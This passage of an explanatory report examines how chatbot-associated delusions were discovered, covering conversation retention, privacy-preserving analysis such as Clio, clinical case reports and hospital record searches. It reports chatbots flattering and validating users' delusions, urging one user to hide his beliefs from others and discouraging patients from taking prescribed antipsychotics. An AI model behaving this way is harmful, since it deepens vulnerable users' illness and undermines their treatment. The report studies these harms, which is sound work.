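| Ordinary ChatGPT account | OpenAI | How a person's conversations change over months |
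| Deleted or temporary ChatGPT chats | OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | What happened recently |
| Business access without retention | The business, if it keeps them | Almost nothing once the model has replied |
| Chat history that only the user can decrypt | The user | Whatever automatic checks record before encryption |
| Model on the user's own computer | The user | Nothing |

Smith (2025) noted in July that ChatGPT does not use the kind of encryption that WhatsApp and Signal use. Those services scramble a message on the sender's device, and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. A chatbot is harder to protect this way because the model has to process the text to answer. Encryption can still protect stored conversations.

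OpenAI can normally examine deleted and temporary chats for only about a month. Eugene Torres's crisis unfolded over one week, so even if he had deleted every chat, the company could have examined the whole episode shortly afterwards. If Adam Raine had done the same, the company could have seen only the last month of a decline that his parents date from autumn 2024. In 2025, a court order in the news organisations' copyright case suspended normal deletion for a time. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI's big privacy problem* (2025), the order did not cover ChatGPT's business and education versions, or software developers whose contracts provide for no data retention.

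Even when a contract prevents a model's developer from keeping conversations, the business that built the app may still keep them all. A companion app running on another company's model, for instance, could hold years of its users' conversations. The app's maker would then be able to see signs of dependence, but it earns money from long conversations. The model's developer could correct the model's behaviour, but would have to rely on what the app's maker chose to tell it.

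When someone runs a model at home, no company receives the conversations. The user can still show them to a doctor or researcher, but someone must first suspect that the chatbot played a part. Nearly all publicly known cases involve services that keep logs, but that may only reflect how popular those services are, since nobody can count the people home models have harmed.

### Analysing conversations without reading them

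Companies can also learn about conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic described one method in *Clio* (2024), five months before Rolling Stone wrote about ChatGPT delusions. The system studies large numbers of conversations with Claude and gives staff only summaries of groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, sets out the steps:

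1. A language model reads each conversation and notes selected features, such as what the user asked for. It has instructions to leave out names and other personal details.
2. Software puts conversations with similar features into the same cluster, and each cluster receives a summary.
3. The system discards clusters that contain few conversations, for example fewer than 50, or few users.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1, for a summary with names or locations, to 5, for one with only general details.

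Anthropic's version ends by arranging the clusters into a hierarchy for staff to browse. *Clio* acknowledges that personal information could still get through if several safeguards fail in the same way. A summary could also reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying any member.

These protections make rare harm harder to find. Suppose 0.01% of conversations show signs of psychosis or mania, the rate OpenAI reported for messages. A sample of a million conversations would contain 100 of them. If these were split evenly among divine missions, secret surveillance and scientific breakthroughs, each cluster would have about 33 conversations, and a minimum cluster size of 50 would remove all three. In a sample of ten million, each cluster would have about 333 conversations and would be kept.

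A larger sample does not help if the conversations end up in the wrong cluster. Software that sorts by request might group students doing mathematics homework with a man who wants help on a proof he believes will save the world. Staff could avoid this by asking the model to note other features, such as whether the user's claims become grander, but only if they already suspected that grandiose beliefs were worth looking for.

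The method also analyzes conversations separately, but these harms can build up in one person across many of them. A user might open a new chat every day for six weeks and seem slightly more convinced of a false belief in each one. Every chat could pass as an odd but harmless discussion, and a cluster summary would not show that 40 of them came from one account. In OpenAI's October figures, signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. If the affected users wrote as many messages as everyone else, about six in seven of their messages would show no sign, and the proportion would be higher if they wrote more.

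A company can track a user over time without anyone reading the conversations. For their study of emotional use, Phang and colleagues fitted a trend to each user's automatic labels and kept only the labels. A company could do the same for signs of delusion, but it would then hold a list of accounts with weekly notes on each owner's apparent mental state. A thief or a court could learn more from that list than from one of Clio's summaries. Developers can see slow harm by linking a person's conversations, which the privacy protections try to prevent. OpenAI accepted a limited version of this tradeoff in 2026, when it began carrying temporary safety notes between chats.

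### Whether privacy held up discovery

There is strong reason to doubt that privacy delayed discovery at OpenAI. The company held the conversations, and its study of emotional use, published on 21 March 2025, had shown that it could label them automatically. Its first count of users with signs of psychosis or mania followed 220 days later. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the count came from a statistical sample of conversations. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI needed new access to users' conversations to take that sample.

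The count came 84 days after OpenAI's acknowledgement of 4 August. If the company had started when its leaders received the puzzling emails and taken as long, it would have had a figure by about 23 June 2025. That date is a rough estimate, because the work may have begun before August and taken more than 84 days. Nobody at OpenAI has said on record that privacy prevented an earlier search.

Because researchers chose not to read any conversations, to protect users' privacy, the March study could not explain why some users showed emotional cues more and more often. A clinician with permission to read even 50 of those users' histories might have noticed beliefs as well as feelings, though that is speculation. The choice was reasonable in a study of loneliness, but it is the clearest case in OpenAI's history of privacy protection limiting what researchers could learn.

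The claim that privacy delays discovery is much stronger for encrypted services, contracts without data retention and chatbots run on home computers, because the developer has nothing to examine. The same may become true of ChatGPT. In a post about its dispute with The New York Times over user data, OpenAI said that it planned to encrypt messages on the user's side, so that nobody else, "even OpenAI", could read them. Fully automatic systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks might reach a small team of reviewers. The company's examples were threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and cybersecurity threats. These would not cover a man who is sure that he has discovered a new kind of mathematics until his life was in danger.

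Automatic checks could still count such people, as long as the company builds the right label before it encrypts the conversations. The greater loss would be the ability to label old conversations, so a company that recognised a new kind of harm could count cases only from that day. No label exists for a harm that nobody has described yet, so this kind of privacy would delay the discovery of unfamiliar harms far more than the detection of known ones.

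### The cost of looking, and how users could consent

Reading intimate conversations is itself a harm, and most of the people harmed are well. In the example of a million users, a company that read every flagged conversation would intrude on about 16 people without signs of illness for each person it correctly identified. The intrusion would be much smaller if clinicians read a random sample to describe a pattern. Someone could reasonably accept the sample but object to permanent screening.

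Once a company holds a conversation, it can't always control who sees it. Sam Altman said in July 2025 that a court could force OpenAI to hand over a user's most sensitive exchanges, and that he wanted them protected like talks with a therapist. Around the same time, users discovered that Google was listing ChatGPT conversations that people had made shareable. Fortune reported on 5 August 2025 that OpenAI had withdrawn the option, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. The Wall Street Journal used publicly indexed conversations to document delusions that month, so readers learned of the problem partly through exposures that some users may not have intended.

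Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI, has warned about the size of the chatbot archive. In February 2026, according to Gizmodo, she proposed either binding independent oversight or a trust with a legal duty to act in users' interests. Gizmodo doubted that oversight would be enough, since Meta had set up an oversight board and then routinely ignored it. In principle, a trust could let outside clinicians study a sample of the records and publish their findings without the company choosing the questions, but nobody has tried this with chatbot records.

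Donated logs avoid the problem of consent. Brooks gave Adler his transcripts, and Stanford researchers used logs supplied by participants to build an inventory of troubling message types and a program that can label such messages automatically. Many participants had been in crisis repeatedly while messaging, so the researchers suggested that giving out crisis line numbers may not work. Logs are dated, so they can also show when a belief first appeared, which a hospital record or a family's memory often cannot. But people donate logs after the harm, when they already suspect the chatbot. The Stanford study had 19 participants, most of them referred by one support group, so it can show how spirals develop but not how common they are.

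Researchers could get a better estimate from a panel of users who agree in advance to have their conversations studied for a year and to answer regular questions about sleep, work and friends. This would help to separate a chatbot's effect from an illness that had already begun. The panel would have to be large, because at OpenAI's rate about 70 of 100,000 members would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but only three or four of 5,000. People who are already suspicious of being watched would be the least likely to join and the most likely to leave, so the panel would probably undercount cases.

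In *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026), OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to be warned in a crisis. A timely warning could help the user, but only people who foresee trouble, or have had it before, are likely to name anyone.

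## When clinicians recognised the cases, 2025 and 2026

Østergaard published a hypothesis in August 2023 that psychiatrists could test with their patients, though developers held the conversations. Clinical evidence appeared more than two years later. On 20 November 2025, Østergaard's research group posted a search of Danish medical records, 200 days after Rolling Stone described the pattern and 24 days after OpenAI published its first count. Psychiatrists in San Francisco published the first detailed account of a patient at about the same time.

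Doctors call such an account a case report. Its writers have examined the patient, so it can include details that newspaper stories usually lack, such as earlier illnesses, drug use and test results. A Danish case shows how easily a hospital could treat such a patient without learning what the chatbot had done.

### A patient who mentioned ChatGPT

A Danish man in his twenties began using ChatGPT heavily while finishing his master's thesis. About three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer made him feel that the program knew him. Over about four weeks, he and ChatGPT built a story about a secret resistance movement, which they called "the Herd". He came to believe that it could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT encouraged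 these beliefs, linked them to news events, and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him.

About eight weeks before his admission, his family noticed that he was elated and unusually talkative. Shortly before he was admitted, he spent two days wandering around the grounds of parliament until the security service asked him to leave, and he contacted several prominent politicians to offer his help. His case closely resembled an invented one in Østergaard's 2023 editorial, in which a user stays up all night with a chatbot, devises a plan to save the planet and emails it to Al Gore.

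The family took him to a psychiatric emergency department, where he said that some of his ideas had developed while he was writing to ChatGPT. Nobody followed this up. To look for other causes, the doctors examined him, tested his blood, recorded his heart's activity and asked about drugs and family illness. They found no physical disease, drug use or family history of serious mental illness. He became agitated on the ward, so they detained and sedated him against his will. He went home on the fifth day.

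Asking about ChatGPT would probably not have changed what the doctors did that first night, but it might have changed the following days, because he kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward and it kept confirming his delusions. He later said he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to be discharged.

About six months later, he read an article in the newspaper Weekendavisen about Americans who had developed delusions while using chatbots. The paper had looked for Danish cases and found none. He wrote to the journalist. The psychiatrist who had treated him read the full log of his conversations before giving the paper an interview.

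His doctors were at first undecided between an acute psychotic disorder and a manic episode with psychotic symptoms, partly because some usual signs of mania were weak or missing. His smartwatch, for instance, showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. But his inflated sense of his own importance was obvious in the chat log, which led them to a final diagnosis of mania. The diagnosis affects his future care because a first manic episode raises the possibility of bipolar disorder.

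The patient's case report appeared on 18 August 2026, more than a year after his admission. Østergaard co-wrote it, so it is not an independent test of his hypothesis, but the sequence of events does not depend on his opinion. The patient is sure that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and both writers agree, though nobody can know this. If the patient had not read that article, the hospital would have had at most a passing mention of ChatGPT to go on.

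### Patients in California, Britain and elsewhere

The San Francisco psychiatrists also had their patient's chat log. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who was already taking medication for depression and a stimulant for attention deficit disorder. After about 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but it also listed traces of his life online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it assured her that she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with him and that ChatGPT was testing her.

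She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after seven days, but the delusions returned three months later. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. Her account had also moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues thought the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They concluded from the first log that the chatbot had helped to form her original delusions, but the relapse led them to conclude that her delusions might not depend on it.

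Pierre and colleagues knew of only one earlier clinical report of psychosis linked to a chatbot, in which a patient had taken sodium bromide at the chatbot's suggestion. That harm came from a specific piece of advice, and a blood test can detect bromide, but there is no such test for weeks of agreement from a chatbot.

Two British reports followed in June 2026. In one of them, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who became manic after taking hallucinogenic mushrooms, ketamine and cocaine. He slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length to GPT-4o, which told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he refused it. The complete transcript continues up to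 his time in the emergency department, where he was waiting for doctors to detain him. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness, but because staff knew about the conversations, they could write "no ChatGPT" into his care plan.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived in an emergency department after a week without sleep, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Doctors admitted her to a children's ward and looked for a physical cause but found none. Her parents took away her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, beginning three months earlier. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives implied that she had supernatural powers. She had a family history of mood disorder, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

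Relatives also supplied the information in two other cases. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who used cannabis and anabolic steroids and believed that unseen forces were targeting him for his work with AI. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose treatment for a first psychotic episode had stalled.

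| Patient | Who told clinicians about the AI use | Case report published |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26, United States | The patient, whose delusions concerned ChatGPT | Late 2025, no earlier than 19 November |
| Man, 41, United States | His father and the patient | 30 December 2025 |
| Man, 19 | His parents, after six weeks of treatment | 18 February 2026 |
| Man in his thirties, United Kingdom | The patient and his partner | 4 June 2026 |
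| Girl, 13, United Kingdom | Her parents, after taking her phone | 30 June 2026 |
| Man in his twenties, Denmark | The patient, in passing at admission and again after reading a newspaper | 18 August 2026 |

Relatives helped reveal the AI use in four of the six cases, as they had in the 2025 press reports. Published cases are also likely to over-represent patients who recovered, because doctors normally need a patient's consent to publish, and someone who still believes a chatbot's story has little reason to hand over the chat log.

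### Why the reports came so late

Many clinicians had seen such patients well before they published anything. Schechner and Jargon (2025) reported in *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* on 28 December that leading psychiatrists had seen or reviewed the files of dozens of these patients in the previous nine months, or since about the end of March. Keith Sakata, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had treated 12 in hospital. His colleague Joseph Pierre had seen a handful, according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

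In January 2026 The New York Times reported the mostly negative experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises them. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated during long conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in California found the same in two of about 30 people she had evaluated for violent felony charges. Adding these figures to the case reports would risk counting patients twice, since one of the examples is evidently the woman who tried to reach her dead brother.

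Clinicians were therefore describing their patients to reporters before they described them to colleagues in print, partly because journals are slow. Caldwell and Ho submitted their report on 15 August 2025. The journal accepted it on 25 September, after 41 days of review and revision, and published it on 30 December, 137 days after submission. The journal that published the UCSF case released it ahead of the printed issue because the topic was timely. Publication delays of months can't account for most of the two years between the hypothesis and the first evidence.

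Psychiatrists taking a history routinely ask about sleep, alcohol and drugs, because each can trigger an episode, but they did not routinely ask about chatbots. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, doctors in the Danish region that Østergaard's group studied did not routinely ask patients about their technology habits, so only patients who happened to mention a chatbot could appear in the results. Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026) covered a proposal in JAMA Psychiatry that clinicians should routinely ask about chatbot use. The proposal was published in spring 2026, more than two and a half years after the editorial.

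Few patients volunteer that they use a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of these, 63.3% had told nobody, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. Some patients reveal that they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it, as happened in the Danish emergency department. The review *The Parallel Consultation* describes this gap as missing clinical evidence.

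A doctor whose patient mentions ChatGPT may reasonably treat it as part of the delusion. Patients with psychosis have long believed that the radio or television was speaking to them, and psychiatrists don't usually conclude that the television made them ill. A chatbot does answer, but the doctor has to read the conversation to learn what it wrote. Hospitals have no diagnostic code for "AI psychosis" and cannot count the cases from their ordinary statistics, so researchers had to search the text of doctors' notes.

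### Two searches of medical records

Østergaard's group searched patient records first. Petrova reports that Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard examined more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients whom the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region had treated between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings of "ChatGPT", which they got by asking ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

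The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The largest group was 11 patients whose delusions had worsened. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about methods of self-injury, and five involved patients with eating disorders who used the chatbot to count calories obsessively. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

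Almost all of the search period fell before Rolling Stone's article of 4 May 2025, so headlines about "ChatGPT psychosis" are unlikely to explain most of these notes. The number of harmful cases rose over time. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes the rise partly to staff becoming more aware of the technology. He called the cases "the tip of the iceberg". The search would also have missed notes that mentioned "Replika" or "Copilot" without the word "chatbot".

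Clinicians at Vanderbilt noticed a rise in patients with AI-related delusions and then checked patient records, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched notes written between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026 on 215,712 people who had received mental health care, and reported the results in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026). They used broader keywords than the Danish group, including "AI" as well as "ChatGPT", but kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. The team posted a first version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, in June 2026, and the journal article followed on 7 October.

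After discarding accidental matches, Bergson and colleagues were left with 73 patients, whom two raters sorted into three groups. In 28 cases, which the researchers called AI psychosis, using a chatbot had worsened the illness. Another 17 patients had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their doctors had recorded no chatbot use. The raters agreed 86.1% of the time, compared with about 35% if they had guessed in the same proportions, and a third researcher settled the disagreements.

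The last group may include some missed cases. A note that a patient fears AI, with no mention of a chatbot, could mean that the patient never used one or that nobody asked. The Danish patient could easily have been put in the wrong group if someone had written down his passing remark without its context.

For the 28 patients with AI psychosis, raters then chose among the four roles that Torous and his colleagues had proposed. The raters agreed 83.3% of the time, but they would have agreed about 47% of the time by chance because one role was so common.

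| Role of the chatbot | Meaning in the Vanderbilt study | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 (64%) |
| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 (21%) |
| Catalyst | Brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 (11%) |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user through repeated exchanges | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 (4%) |

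The absence of chatbots in the co-author role, the one closest to a delusional spiral, is probably a result of the method. Medical notes are less able to reveal this role than any other. A doctor's note may record that a patient talked to ChatGPT every night and believed that it agreed with him, but only the log shows a story growing from one exchange to the next. The Danish patient and ChatGPT developed their resistance movement this way, and his doctors learned this only when they read the conversations.

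Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral group and 29% of those with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. The difference could also arise because doctors search harder for triggers in a first episode than in later ones. Twenty-five of the 28 patients had already taken psychiatric medication, so a first psychotic episode was usually not a patient's first psychiatric treatment.

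Bergson and colleagues found that doctors had recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the search period, about 16 would have fallen after that date. The excess fits what is known about GPT-4o's sycophancy, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were also growing, and the notes named ChatGPT in only 15 cases.

The other four cases matter more for dating the discovery. Doctors at one American hospital had recorded them by May 2024, about a year before Rolling Stone's article, but no one published an account of them as a group until 2026. Four notes among hundreds of thousands would not have stood out unless someone was searching. Østergaard had already given a reason to search in his editorial, and searching required little more than a list of keywords and people to read the results.

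### Torous and the missing wave

John Torous, the Harvard psychiatrist who helped devise the four roles, expected a wave of patients when he began reading about AI psychosis. "But the wave never came", Harvard Gazette wrote in 2026. Torous said his colleagues generally agreed that patients were not arriving at hospital and saying "AI caused this".

The Vanderbilt figures are consistent with his experience. The 28 cases are 0.013% of the patients who received mental health care there, and the 24 recorded after GPT-4o's release average about one a month across the whole medical centre. Most of its clinicians would have seen none. Cases can also cluster around a specialist, as they did with the Vanderbilt psychologist who had seven patients in a year and may have treated some of the same people. The Danish search found a similar rate, with worsened delusions in 11 of 54,000 patients, or 0.02%.

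The similarity between the hospital's figure and OpenAI's estimates of October 2025 means little, although Bergson and colleagues remark that their figure "converges" with them. OpenAI counted signs of illness in a single week, whatever the cause, while the hospital counted, over more than three years, patients whose chatbot use had made a diagnosed illness worse. The hospital's percentage also depends on its denominator, which included everyone treated for anxiety or depression. If, hypothetically, one patient in 20 had a psychotic disorder, the rate among those with psychosis would be about 0.26%, 20 times as high.

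The harm could be rare even if most cases went unrecorded. If only one in six affected patients had told a doctor, roughly the share of young people in the American survey who had told a trusted adult, Vanderbilt would have had about 170 cases instead of 28, still under 0.1% of its mental health patients. The calculation is only illustrative, because the survey covered a different group.

Torous's observation carries some weight because he directs a digital psychiatry division and is more likely than most doctors to ask about chatbots. But his test for a wave would miss patients like the Danish man, who told the hospital about ChatGPT but did not blame the chatbot until months later. It would also miss people with delusions who never reach a hospital.

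Surveys of clinicians give much higher figures, partly because they count clinicians instead of patients. If each of 1,000 psychologists sees 100 patients a year and one patient in 500 has the problem, about 18% of the psychologists will see at least one case. In an American Psychological Association survey, 15% of respondents said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions related to chatbots, and 36% had noticed some dependency, according to PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*. Dependency hardly appears in the two record searches, perhaps because it seldom leads to hospital treatment and has no diagnosis of its own.

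JMIR's *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that 31 of 93 respondents had encountered a case, directly or through a close colleague. The question was about patients whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced, but the published table describes the answers as encounters with anyone using AI for mental health purposes, which is far more common.

To find out which explanation matters more, a hospital could spend a year asking every new patient with psychosis whether they use chatbots and, with permission, reading the logs of those who do. If few had used chatbots heavily, Torous would be right that the cases are rare. Clinicians have only recently had a guide for such questions. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, published in September 2026, covers how and why patients use AI, their attachment to it, and its effects on their grip on reality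 and daily life. UCSF and Stanford University plan a study comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records.

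## How many cases would occur anyway, and what can be attributed to chatbots

Some of the patients whom doctors identified in Denmark and Tennessee would have become psychotic even if chatbots had never existed. How many depends on the base rate, which is how often a condition occurs in a population regardless of the suspected cause. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of first episodes among adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases a year per 100,000 people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If they fell ill at that rate, about 213,000 would develop a psychotic disorder each year, or about 4,100 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect.

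This figure is rough. The pooled rate has a 95% interval of 22.0 to 31.7, which corresponds to 176,000 to 254,000 users a year, and the rates in individual studies varied much more widely. About four-fifths of the studies came from Europe. Young adults, who have a higher risk, probably also make up a larger share of ChatGPT's users than of the general population.

Many of these people would be using a chatbot heavily when they fell ill, by coincidence. In one survey of young Americans who had used AI, about 13% used chatbots several times a day. If the same share applied to the 213,000, more than 28,000 people a year would have a first episode during a period of heavy use. That is many times the several hundred cases that reporters, support groups and hospitals have collected, so those cases don't show that chatbots caused any of the illnesses, or that chatbots are harmless. If chatbots made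 psychosis 10% more common among their users, there would be about 21,000 extra cases a year, which would be hard to tell apart from the roughly 213,000 that would have happened anyway.

The 213,000 also cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The base rate counts people who fall ill for the first time during a year, while OpenAI's figure covers everyone who showed signs in a single week, including people who have been ill for 20 years and healthy people the classifier flagged by mistake. Connecting the two requires knowing how long people go on showing signs. If new patients did so for 2.6 years on average, ordinary illness alone would account for all 560,000. If they did so for three months, it would account for about 53,000, and the rest would need another explanation, such as relapses,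 mania without psychosis, false alarms or the chatbot. OpenAI's figure is therefore compatible with the chatbot causing no harm or a great deal of it.

Sam Altman made a version of the base-rate argument in reply to criticism from Elon Musk. According to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*, he wrote that almost a billion people used ChatGPT and that "some of them may be in very fragile mental states". The arithmetic supports him, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT affects the ill people who use it. If thousands of users fall ill every week for unrelated reasons, the company has all the more reason to check how its chatbot answers them.

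### Four things a chatbot might have done

People who argue about "AI psychosis" often have different claims in mind. A chatbot might have supplied the theme of a delusion, worsened an illness, made an episode happen sooner, or caused one that would otherwise never have happened. Each claim implies something different about what would have happened without the chatbot.

| Claim | Without the chatbot | Evidence needed |
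|---|---|---|
| It supplied the theme | The same illness with a different story | What the patient believes |
| It worsened the illness | A milder or shorter episode | Dated logs and clinical notes, compared with those of similar patients who did not use a chatbot this way |
| It brought the episode forward | The same episode, months or years later | A rise in new cases that later fades, with no change in how many people ever fall ill |
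| It caused the episode | No episode at all | A lasting rise in how many people ever fall ill, beyond what other causes explain |

The claim that a chatbot supplied the theme of a delusion is the easiest to prove and the least alarming. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, regard delusions about chatbots as a continuation of those about radio and television, although they think a chatbot's ability to reply raises the stakes. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that if someone who is developing schizophrenia decides a chatbot has supernatural powers, taking the chatbot away will probably not stop the illness.

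The claim that chatbots worsen illness has better support than the claims that they cause it or affect when it begins, partly because some of the ways they could worsen it are simple and well understood. The 19-year-old whose treatment had stalled spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah. According to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026), it validated his fears about medication and encouraged him not to take it. An antipsychotic doesn't work if the patient skips it, so explaining why he stayed ill doesn't require a new theory of psychosis. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, but they also taught him about his illness, addressed his chatbot use and helped him to see people again, so the case doesn't show how much each change contributed.

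No one can tell from a single patient's history whether a chatbot brought an episode forward or caused one that would never have happened, because no one knows what the following years would have been like without the chatbot. Torous's "catalyst" role covers both possibilities. They would affect the number of episodes in a population differently. Suppose chatbots bring 1,000 episodes a year forward by two years. The annual count rises by 1,000 for two years, then returns to its old level because each year's early cases are missing from a later year. If chatbots instead cause 1,000 episodes a year that would never have happened, the count stays 1,000 higher for as long as people use them. Bringing an episode forward is still a serious harm, since a student who falls ill at 20 instead of 22 may never finish a degree.

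Sceptics object most strongly to the claim that chatbots cause psychosis. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that a person's predisposition seems to matter even in post-traumatic stress disorder and drug-induced psychosis, which have a recognised cause. It compares the most careless use of "AI-induced psychosis" to speaking of "job loss psychosis". This is a good objection to the idea that a chatbot can make anyone psychotic. But a chatbot could still be one cause of psychosis in a predisposed person who might otherwise never have had an episode.

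Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at UCSF, thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* he says he prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which considers whether the condition deserves its own diagnosis, also warns that the popular term makes an unproven causal claim. It raises the possibility of doctors keeping the existing diagnoses and recording AI use as a factor that triggered or prolonged an episode.

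Headlines tend to make the strongest claim. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2 October 2026) reported on a research paper about emotional relationships with chatbots. Its headline said chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, but its opening sentence described only a link between extensive use and severe outcomes.

*In Search Of AI Psychosis*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, compares chatbot delusions to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which an isolated person adopts the delusion of a psychotic companion. Separating the two usually cures the person who adopted the delusion. If a chatbot had the same effect as the companion, the user's delusion should fade once the conversations stopped, whereas schizophrenia would continue. A family could notice this difference without a study, but recovery in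 one patient would still be weak evidence, since many people also start medication and catch up on sleep when they stop chatting.

### Illness as a reason for heavy use

Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. Heavy chatbot use may likewise be an early sign of illness rather than its cause, a possibility epidemiologists call reverse causation. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often use search engines to ask about their delusional perceptions, and that chatbots can replace search engines for this. Someone who has begun to suspect the neighbours would therefore talk to a chatbot more and more in the weeks before a breakdown, whatever it replied.

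Even if a person turned to a chatbot because they were already ill, its agreement may have made the illness worse. Dated logs can help show the order of events, but psychosis often follows a long period of milder symptoms, so the first strange message in a log may come well after the illness began.

The best evidence on who uses chatbots heavily comes from *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026). In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Excluding incomplete and inattentive answers left 952 people, 846 of whom had used generative AI. Participants completed a 21-item questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis and how distressing they were, and a distress score of 20 or more counted as elevated risk.

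| Among people who had used AI | Elevated risk (241 people) | Low risk (605 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Used chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Saw AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| Agreed that AI told them things only they could understand | 25.3% | 7.6% |

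People at elevated risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried AI, and the length of their sessions did not clearly differ. But they used chatbots more often and treated them more like people. Of those who used chatbots several times a day, 47% had an elevated risk score, compared with 26% of less frequent users. A researcher who checked both groups' medical records a few years later would therefore expect more psychosis among the frequent users even if chatbots had caused none of it. However, the survey measured chatbot use and risk at the same time, so the figures would look the same if frequent use had raised the scores.

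An elevated score is a reason to see a clinician, but it is not a diagnosis. About 28% of the sample had one, while roughly one adult in 3,800 develops a psychotic disorder in a year. The two questionnaires also overlap, since someone who believes that other people are plotting will probably agree that AI has revealed the plot. Some of the statements measure distrust as much as delusion. The most commonly endorsed statement described AI as a means for the powerful to take over the world, and 31% of the elevated-risk group and 15% of the low-risk group agreed with it. Prolific's participants may also use online tools more than other young adults. Buck and Maheux conclude only that conversations related to symptoms may be common in this group, and leave open whether these conversations do harm or good.

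### Sleep, drugs and a growing number of users

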